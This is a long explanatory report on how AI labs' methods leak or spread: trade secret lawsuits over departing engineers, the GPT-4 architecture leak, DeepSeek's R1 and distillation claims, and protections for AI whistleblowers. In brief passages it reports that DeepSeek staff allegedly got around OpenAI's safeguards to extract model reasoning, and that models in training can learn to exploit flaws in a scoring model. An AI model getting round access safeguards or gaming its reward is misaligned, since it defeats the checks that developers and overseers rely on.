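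Specific details that an engineer remembers can be trade secrets too, because the Act covers "all forms and types" of technical information, not only documents. The engineer is not allowed to tell his new colleagues the schedule or use it in their models. But he does nothing wrong by remembering it, so his old employer has no claim until he discloses it, uses it or clearly threatens to.

General skill belongs to the engineer, but it is hard to separate from the confidential details he remembers. By watching his employer's confidential training runs, for example, he learns that unstable runs often need smaller adjustments. Many American states let companies avoid this dispute by having staff sign non-compete agreements, which bar them from working for a competitor for a period after they leave. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, doesn't enforce these agreements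 against ordinary employees.

California courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" argument, which companies can use in many other places. It holds that a former employee's new job is so similar to his old one that he is bound to use his former employer's secrets. A California court rejected this argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. An engineer who takes no files and keeps confidential details to himself can therefore start the same job at a competitor the next day.

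### xAI's case against Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024, when it had about 20 engineers. He helped train Grok, its main model, and worked with every part of the technology behind it. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files on 25 July 2025 from his work laptop to storage he controlled. That day he also received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and on 1 August he signed a certificate saying he had returned everything.

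xAI found the upload on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software that detects such copying. That was 17 days after the upload, much faster than the 19 months Google took with Linwei Ding, but Li had already left.

xAI alleges that Li deleted logs and renamed and compressed the files to hide what he was doing. It also alleges that he admitted this at two meetings in August, with his lawyer present, and wrote the admission down by hand. He then agreed to let experts search his devices and accounts. But according to xAI, he left out the password to the most important account, which he had changed after the company confronted him, and his lawyer said he didn't remember it. Li has denied wrongdoing, as The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reported. If the handwritten statement is as xAI describes it, it is strong evidence that he took files. It wouldn't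 show that each file contained a trade secret or that anyone else had seen one.

xAI is vague about what the files contained. It calls them "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features superior to ChatGPT's, and claims they could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. It lists model weights among the things it keeps secret, but its description of what Li copied doesn't mention them. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) says he was accused of stealing xAI's "entire code base". Companies have good reason to be vague in a public court filing, but outsiders can't judge from such a description whether the files could really save a competitor billions.

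On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, a short-term order meant to prevent harm while a case gets under way. Li's lawyer had conceded that she would issue one, but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, because Li was also under criminal investigation. Lin asked both sides for written arguments on that point.

The terms are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which is the version Lin signed, despite its title. She gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and accounts for examination and to list everywhere he had kept xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed that all of it had been deleted, he could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. The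 order was due to run until 7 October unless the court extended it.

This restriction was stricter than many non-competes, but it lasted only until xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. Li could then have taken a job anywhere, still remembering what he had learned at xAI but bound by his duty not to reveal or use its secrets. Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order but did not find that Li had stolen trade secrets. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, according to Beck Reed Riden.

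### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. Two of them, Li and an engineer called Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code while in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter.

xAI alleged that the recruiter told Li about a link to what it believed was online storage, and that he uploaded the code the next day. In OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike Allegations* (2025), the company's lawyers answered that the link led to hiring paperwork. They also pointed out that, by xAI's own account, Li had uploaded the code to his personal account and not to OpenAI's.

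xAI alleged that Fraiture sent code from his work laptop to a personal device on 31 July. It also alleged that he deleted the code before joining OpenAI on 2 September, while he was on garden leave, a period when an employee stays on the payroll but away from work. OpenAI argued that he couldn't have used code he no longer had. This is a good argument about the files, but it doesn't cover anything he remembered from them.

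xAI and OpenAI also argued about a finance executive who had moved to a job involving OpenAI's data centres. xAI said he had called its data centre operations its "secret sauce". OpenAI replied that he had said this of the data centre team. The difference matters because a competitor can lawfully hire the team's members, but a confidential plan for running the data centres might be a trade secret.

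Lin signalled in January 2026 that she would probably side with OpenAI, and on 24 February she dismissed the suit but let xAI revise it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal, or that its new employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI (Brittain, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026). The restraining order against Li had protected xAI's files but made its task harder, because xAI could not argue that he used them at OpenAI when the order had kept him from working there.

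xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused on 9 March because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The revised complaint shifted the dispute to training methods that Li might have explained in a presentation he allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* describes xAI's theory that OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4, which came out that July. OpenAI was allegedly "lagging" in post-training and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task, and Li understood both.

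On 15 June, Lin dismissed this version too, and barred xAI from bringing the same claims again. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that treating such questions as attempts to obtain secrets would expose employers to lawsuits whenever they asked. xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so.

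Both dismissals came at a stage when a judge doesn't weigh evidence, but assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a case. The rulings therefore don't establish whether OpenAI learned anything from Li, or even whether he gave the presentation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* describes the presentation as one he gave, but OpenAI had told the court that it never happened.

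Asking candidates about their work isn't always legally safe, however. In April 2026 a federal judge in California barred the defendants in a trade secrets case from using, disclosing or destroying confidential information while the case continues, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). One defendant, a company that labels data for AI developers, had allegedly obtained the information by interviewing, and then hiring, a competitor's employee.

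### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over secrets that former Apple employees allegedly took to OpenAI. The reported allegations concern unreleased devices, components, manufacturing and suppliers, not how to train AI models. OpenAI is developing a hardware product, and its chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, used to lead iPhone design at Apple.

Apple accuses OpenAI itself of misconduct, an allegation Lin had found missing from xAI's first case. OpenAI's interviewers allegedly asked some candidates to bring parts, prototypes or design files, according to Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?*. OpenAI also allegedly advised departing Apple staff not to name their new employer and to delay resigning to keep access to confidential data, according to The Decoder's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly running a "coordinated campaign"*.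 If Apple can prove this, it won't need to rely on suspicious timing. Apple has since claimed that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. When Apple sued, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI or the two former employees named in the suit had done anything wrong.

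### What a new employer learns from memory

RAND's study of algorithmic insights lists former employees as one way those insights leave a company. An engineer who changes employer can tell his new colleagues which method his old team settled on, and his knowledge of what didn't work can also be very useful.

Suppose ten methods look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $5 million to test. A team that tests them in random order will need 5.5 tests on average, at a cost of $27.5 million. If a new colleague knows that six of them fail, four are left, and the average drops to 2.5 tests and $12.5 million. That saves the team $15 million, even though the colleague doesn't know which method works. Knowing that would have saved $22.5 million, so knowing the six failures is worth two-thirds as much as knowing the answer.

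A method that failed in a small model may succeed in a larger one, so a new colleague's warning about it could put a team off a good idea. But because training runs are expensive, even an unreliable warning may be useful.

A failed experiment can be a trade secret, since it has economic value as long as competitors don't know about it. But it would be very hard to catch anyone using one. An engineer might only tell the new team "I wouldn't bother with that", and the team would not run the experiment. No file would move, so the kind of software that caught Li would have nothing to detect, and there would be nothing in the finished model to compare with the old employer's.

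Companies that suspect a competitor of using their secrets usually look for similarities. Beck Reed Riden describes a case in which the software company Autodesk pointed out that a competitor's product had the same odd bugs as its own. In another, the self-driving car company WeRide sued a competitor that demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction.

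Both arguments are weaker for AI training. Someone who rewrites a method from memory won't reproduce the bugs in the original code. Fast progress isn't suspicious in itself, because the whole field moves quickly. xAI told the court that OpenAI took seven years to release its first chatbot, and that xAI built arguably the world's most advanced model in two. By the reasoning in the WeRide case, that speed might look like evidence against xAI, but a more ordinary explanation is that a newcomer can use published research and hire people who have done similar work.

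Sarah Tishler, the lawyer who wrote Beck Reed Riden's analysis, sees a further obstacle in that even the developers don't fully understand how their models work. This is true, but it probably matters less than she suggests. Even if nobody can explain how a model produces a particular answer, its developer has the code that trained it and usually records of the experiments. A court that ordered OpenAI to hand these over could learn a lot about its methods. But a plaintiff needs a plausible case before it gets to see such records, and xAI never got that far. Even then, the records might show when a team adopted a method but not who suggested it or where that person learned it.

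### How many people move

In the lawsuits, xAI says eight of its employees went to OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work there. Apple's figure covers people who left at any time and in any kind of job, so it is a poor guide to how many AI researchers change companies each year. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left, but did not say how many joined a competitor.

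None of these figures measures movement from American laboratories to Chinese companies. xAI mentions that Li is a Chinese citizen and warns that "foreign entities" could use its data, but he had accepted a job at OpenAI. Ding tried to take his experience from Google to China, but one case can't show how common such moves are.

A valuable method can spread even if engineers rarely change employer. If each person who knows it independently has a hypothetical 10 percent chance of joining a competitor in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 96 percent with 30 people and 41 percent with five. Limiting how many people know the method therefore helps even a company that trusts all its staff.

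### Should engineers be free to move?

The first argument for mobility is that it benefits the engineers. Someone who specialises in training very large models has only a few possible employers, and most of them compete with one another, so a non-compete would keep him out of his profession for as long as it lasted. It would also make it harder to resign from a company whose treatment of staff or approach to safety he objected to.

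Engineers who change employer also spread good practice and save companies from repeating one another's mistakes. They help new companies catch up, which increases competition and so helps customers. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, Tishler makes the legal point that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". People who think AI is advancing too fast may see the faster progress that comes from these moves as a drawback.

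The commercial argument for restricting engineers' moves between employers is that a developer that pays for a hundred failed experiments gets less from them if a competitor can hire someone who remembers the results. In theory, this should discourage companies from doing expensive research. But AI companies in California have kept spending billions without enforceable non-competes, so the effect can't be overwhelming.

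People who treat secrecy as a safeguard worry that a foreign company or government could learn training methods just by offering someone a better job. Non-competes would be a poor way to prevent this. They would mostly stop engineers from moving between American companies, which can already sue one another in American courts. Engineers who moved abroad for good would be much harder to stop, because American courts have little power over them or their new employers.

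Companies can already use garden leave as a compromise, as xAI did with Fraiture. The engineer keeps his salary, and his knowledge gets older before he takes it to a competitor. A few months might be long enough to protect details of a model about to be released, but too short for a method that would stay useful for years. Garden leave is also expensive, since xAI had offered Li and Fraiture millions of dollars in cash and shares. A company would probably reserve it for the few people whose knowledge it most wants to protect.

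## How GPT-4's design and o1's reasoning method became known

A design or training method can reach competitors without an engineer changing employer or anyone copying a file. OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4 in March 2023, and outsiders published detailed figures within four months. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the reasoning. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model called R1 and explained how it had trained the model. No one has publicly shown that stolen files played a part in either case.

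### The GPT-4 figures

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, as Weaving Words (2026) notes. The company gave competition and safety as its reasons.

On 10 July 2023, SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI, published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), using information it had gathered "from many sources". Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI was hiding the design because others could replicate it, not for safety reasons. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. The details were behind a paywall, but by the next day someone had posted them on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*.

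The main claim was that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and a small part of the network selects a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

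The Decoder listed most of the leaked figures, and Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software company's summary, gives those for compute:

- about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, over ten times as many parameters as GPT-3
- 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token
- about 13 trillion tokens of training text
- about 2.15 × 10²⁵ calculations in training, on roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days
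- a training cost of about $63 million

### Weighing the leak

OpenAI has never confirmed any of these figures, but an outsider can check whether they are consistent. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, and for a mixture of experts the parameter figure includes only those that process each token. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ by 6 × 13 trillion gives about 276 billion parameters per token. The two experts that process each token account for 222 billion, which leaves 54 billion for the parts of the model that every token passes through. Adding those 54 billion to all 16 experts gives 1.83 trillion, which matches the leaked total.

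The hardware figures are also consistent. An A100 can theoretically do up to 312 trillion calculations per second, so 25,000 of them could do up to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ in 95 days. GPT-4's training would have needed a third of that, and large training runs commonly achieve about that share of the maximum.

A careless hoaxer would probably have got some of this wrong, but a careful one could have made the numbers match. Whoever compiled them may also have calculated some from the others. The training cost looks like one of these, because it works out at about $1.10 per chip-hour. Someone may have multiplied the hours by a rental price without seeing OpenAI's accounts.

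GPT-4's speed and price gave outsiders more evidence about its design. Patel and Wong pointed out that it wrote at human reading speed and cost only $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. A dense model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would have to read 2 terabytes from memory for every token. At 33 tokens per second, that is about 67 terabytes per second, but a server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips can read only about 27. They concluded that GPT-4 must use only some of its parameters at a time. This reasoning is sound if the model has over a trillion parameters, but a much smaller dense model would also have been fast and cheap.

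Other claims about GPT-4's design support SemiAnalysis's account only if they come from different sources. In June 2023, the programmer George Hotz had described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. His total agrees with SemiAnalysis's, but his number of experts doesn't. He and SemiAnalysis may have had separate sources, or the same rumour may have changed as people repeated it.

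The best support for the total came in March 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, so he was in a position to know, but he didn't name GPT-4 and could have been repeating the published figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations and labels the estimate "likely". This is so close to the leaked number that Epoch may have partly relied on it.

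The reports of GPT-4's total size and its use of a mixture of experts are therefore probably right. The evidence for the number of experts and the amount of training text comes mostly from the leak. The claims about where the text came from are weaker still, since The Decoder described the use of Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and textbooks as speculation.

SemiAnalysis didn't name its sources. They could have been OpenAI employees, suppliers or people repeating what they had heard. No one has publicly connected them to the hacker who had read OpenAI's internal messages earlier that year. The firm had outlined the architecture in January 2023, before GPT-4 came out. Analysts can combine what people tell them with what they infer from prices and speeds, so a company can't prevent such reports just by stopping its staff from talking.

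Competitors learned from the leak that a mixture of experts worked in a model as good as GPT-4, which could have saved them some expensive experiments. But the basic idea was already public, and the figures alone weren't enough to build GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model that did, is dense, so it doesn't use the leaked design.

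### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI disclosed a good deal about o1 on the day it came out. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The model did better with longer training and with more time to think. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, an earlier model.

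OpenAI published a few of o1's chains of thought as examples, but customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI said its reasons for withholding the full version included "competitive advantage" and wanting to monitor the model's unedited thoughts. OpenAI didn't explain how it scored the model's attempts or what problems it trained the model on.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model it had already pretrained. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning that followed. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks each one against the known solution or, for code, runs tests on it. The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the other answers in the group:

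*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer scores 0, so the model learns nothing from that question.

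DeepSeek gave the model no human examples of reasoning at this stage. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The output of this version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of example conversations, then used more reinforcement learning and further examples.

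In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did better than o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of tests and put R1 about 12 points behind o1 on a 100-point scale. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1's first release. DeepSeek therefore published a competitive model and its method within 130 days, but may have taken longer to catch up fully.

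R1 showed outsiders one method that works for training a model like o1, which may be all a competitor needs. It didn't reveal exactly how OpenAI trained o1, and OpenAI may have used a quite different method.

### Independent discovery, hints and staff talk

DeepSeek was already working on this kind of training in February 2024, when it published GRPO in a paper about mathematics, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. In January 2025 Mark Chen, who helped lead OpenAI's research, wrote that DeepSeek's R1 paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is good evidence because OpenAI had little to gain from saying it. But Chen was judging from the paper, and he said only "some of the core ideas", so DeepSeek may have missed others or got them elsewhere.

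DeepSeek also had plenty of public hints. Reporters had been writing since November 2023 about an OpenAI project to improve reasoning, code-named Q* and later Strawberry. Cloutier and colleagues point to OpenAI's paper on scoring each step of a solution and its hiring of Noam Brown, known for poker programs that plan ahead. They add that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models reason longer before answering.

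Some hints could have misled a competitor. The OpenAI paper describes training a second model to score the reasoning steps, but DeepSeek avoided such models for reasoning tasks because the model being trained can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. DeepSeek got its results with simpler rules that checked only the final answer and the format.

The release of o1 probably helped more, because it showed that the approach was worth the money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, a small academic team had built a similar program from little more than a broad description. Their program scored about 80 percent on an accuracy measure, against 90 for AlphaFold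 2.

OpenAI's staff may have told outsiders more than the company intended. Epoch AI lists gossip between researchers as one way methods spread, and relays a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic may have heard something from OpenAI staff, or may already have been working on the same idea. Nobody has produced evidence that an OpenAI employee told DeepSeek anything confidential. In an authorised talk in October 2024, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* and posted on OpenAI's forum, three researchers explained the role of reinforcement learning in o1.

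### The distillation allegation

In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said instead that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built on other people's published work.

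The allegation became more specific in April 2025, when the House Select Committee on China announced the results of an investigation in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1, according to Mahmood's (2026) later testimony. CyberScoop reported that an unnamed OpenAI executive had written to the committee that DeepSeek employees got around safeguards to extract the models' reasoning.

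In February 2026, OpenAI told the committee in a memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party services that hid the requests' origin. OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, The News reported. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about the memo. OpenAI hasn't published the account records, and a congressional committee's conclusion is not a court finding. Even if DeepSeek's staff collected outputs, they might have used them for testing or for a model other than R1.

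DeepSeek denied the claim about R1 when it submitted its paper to the journal Nature for peer review, saying that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to train V3-Base might have contained text from OpenAI's models, though not intentionally, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports outside researchers' views on the denial. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found it as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure the denial was true, but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the method probably worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

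OpenAI had also made distillation harder by hiding o1's reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* cited a person who had spoken to OpenAI researchers. According to that person, the researchers believed some competitors were training on o1's chains of thought anyway. Fortune suggested that o1's visible, step-by-step answers could have been enough to help competitors.

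But distillation could explain only part of what DeepSeek achieved. A thousand of o1's answers might help another model reason in the same style, but DeepSeek couldn't learn from them how OpenAI had trained o1. It still had to find a reinforcement learning method that worked. It could have developed its own method and also used OpenAI's outputs to improve the result.

### Why catching up doesn't reveal the route

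Independent discovery, hints, gossip and distillation could each have led to a model like R1 by early 2025, so R1's appearance is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

DeepSeek's catching up with o1 is weak evidence that it trained on o1's answers. This can be shown with Bayes' rule, a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose an investigator starts with a 40 percent suspicion that DeepSeek will train on o1's answers. He thinks DeepSeek has a 60 percent chance of catching up within five months if it does, and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. When DeepSeek catches up in that time, his suspicion should rise only to (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 44 percent.

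Records of how DeepSeek used OpenAI's models would be far more useful. The investigator might have a 90 percent chance of finding incriminating records if DeepSeek had trained on the models' answers, and a 5 percent chance if it hadn't. Finding them would then raise his estimate of the probability that it had from 44 to about 94 percent. (All these probabilities are invented.) DeepSeek's dated experiment records could support the opposite conclusion, but it hasn't published those either.

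Similarities between models are harder to interpret. The Decoder noticed that many of R1's weaknesses matched those OpenAI had reported for o1. Copying could explain this, but the same kind of training could also have caused the same problems at both companies. Some researchers compare the words that different models overuse. Epoch AI wrote that such comparisons might suggest DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's, but it wasn't sure how much weight to give them. A model trained on web pages full of chatbot text may pick up the same habits without its developer intending it.

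### How far open-weight models trail

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher. Epoch's earlier analysis, which ended in October 2025, found an average of three months.

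The real gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and companies sometimes hold back their best models. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

A short lag doesn't mean the models are nearly equal. In June 2026, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, while the best closed model by then scored 60. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that knowing how long ago the leader was at a follower's level doesn't tell us how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

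The lag does limit what some secrets are worth. If anyone can download an equally capable model four months after a closed one comes out, the closed model's secrets can't keep that capability scarce for much more than four months, however the competitor caught up.

A method may stay secret for longer than this, because a company may have used it long before the release. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A method that makes training cheaper can also keep saving its owner money after competitors have matched the first model built with it.

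The time competitors take to catch up is a poor measure of how much information leaks. Companies that publish their weights may catch up without a leak because they have good researchers, read the same papers and distill other models. A company could also know every secret and still fall behind because it had too few chips. Epoch AI notes that even a company that learned a new method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. A competitor that takes only four months may have had inside information, but it may also have started work before the release, as DeepSeek did with GRPO.

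## Employees who disclose information in the public interest

Some people disclose an AI company's secrets because they think the public or a regulator ought to know about a danger. An engineer who tells a newspaper about a failed safety test without permission is leaking, as is one who sends a competitor the training code, but they have different purposes and usually disclose different information. A regulator needs to know what a model did, what was found in the company's tests and whether the company kept its promises. This rarely requires the training method, which is the kind of information a competitor wants in order to build a better model.

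Confidentiality agreements typically cover whatever the company hasn't published, so the same clause forbids both public-interest warnings and leaks of trade secrets. One disclosure can also be both. If an employee warns that an unreleased model can break into other companies' servers, competitors learn what the model can do. Warnings about weak security are especially hard to support safely, because the best evidence is a description of how to break in.

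### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals in The Information and wrote that it wasn't clear what either man had leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had written a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. "That's the leak," he said, according to NDTV. Transformer reported that he also said he had removed the sensitive material first and that sharing documents this way was normal at OpenAI. By his account, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. He answered that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable.

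This description of the document is his own. If it is accurate, the document was of very little use to a competitor, who couldn't learn how to train a model from a target date.

Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of his security memo to the board. OpenAI denies that his concerns were the reason. Outsiders can't settle this without the company's records. But his colleagues could see that he lost his job the year after he took a security concern to the board, which may have discouraged them from doing the same.

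### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024).

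The agreement contained a nondisclosure clause, which protects confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism, even when it is based entirely on public facts. The non-disparagement clause therefore does nothing to keep a training method from a competitor.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision (quoted in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Someone then leaked hundreds of company documents to Vox. Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but he may not have read every clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman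 in a 2025 court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It promised to remove the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). (In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.) Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. Most former employees could now say publicly that OpenAI was careless, but they still had to keep its internal information confidential, including evidence that might support the claim.

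The next month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. According to Whistleblower Network News, they argued that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for disclosures to the SEC and so broke federal rules that protect whistleblowers. AP reported that they asked the agency, in a letter dated 1 July, to enforce its rules swiftly. Even if a company never enforces such an agreement, an employee who believes it is binding may stay silent.

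The SEC responded to the complaint, but reporters could not determine whether it had opened an investigation, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. The headline is the whistleblowers' allegation, not a finding by the SEC.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Seven had left OpenAI, four still worked there, and six of the 13 stayed anonymous. The signatories argued that AI companies know much more about the dangers of their systems than they tell governments or the public, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories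 weren't illegal.

They asked companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not punish critics by withholding money they have earned
- provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let staff raise concerns about risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

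The request about publishing confidential information conflicts most directly with a company's secrecy. The signatories limited it by agreeing to avoid unnecessary disclosures and to use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. But they didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee may think the board ignored his concern when it had investigated and found nothing wrong. A company would be reluctant to leave that judgement to each employee, because it can't withdraw information once it is published. If the company alone decides, though, the employee has little protection when the company is at fault.

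The letter came with few concrete allegations. In the accompanying press coverage, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the signatories' agreements may have kept them from saying more. That is plausible, but they may also have had nothing worse to report.

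### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers when no law has been broken. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives this protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include certain kinds of harm from a model and some thefts of model weights.

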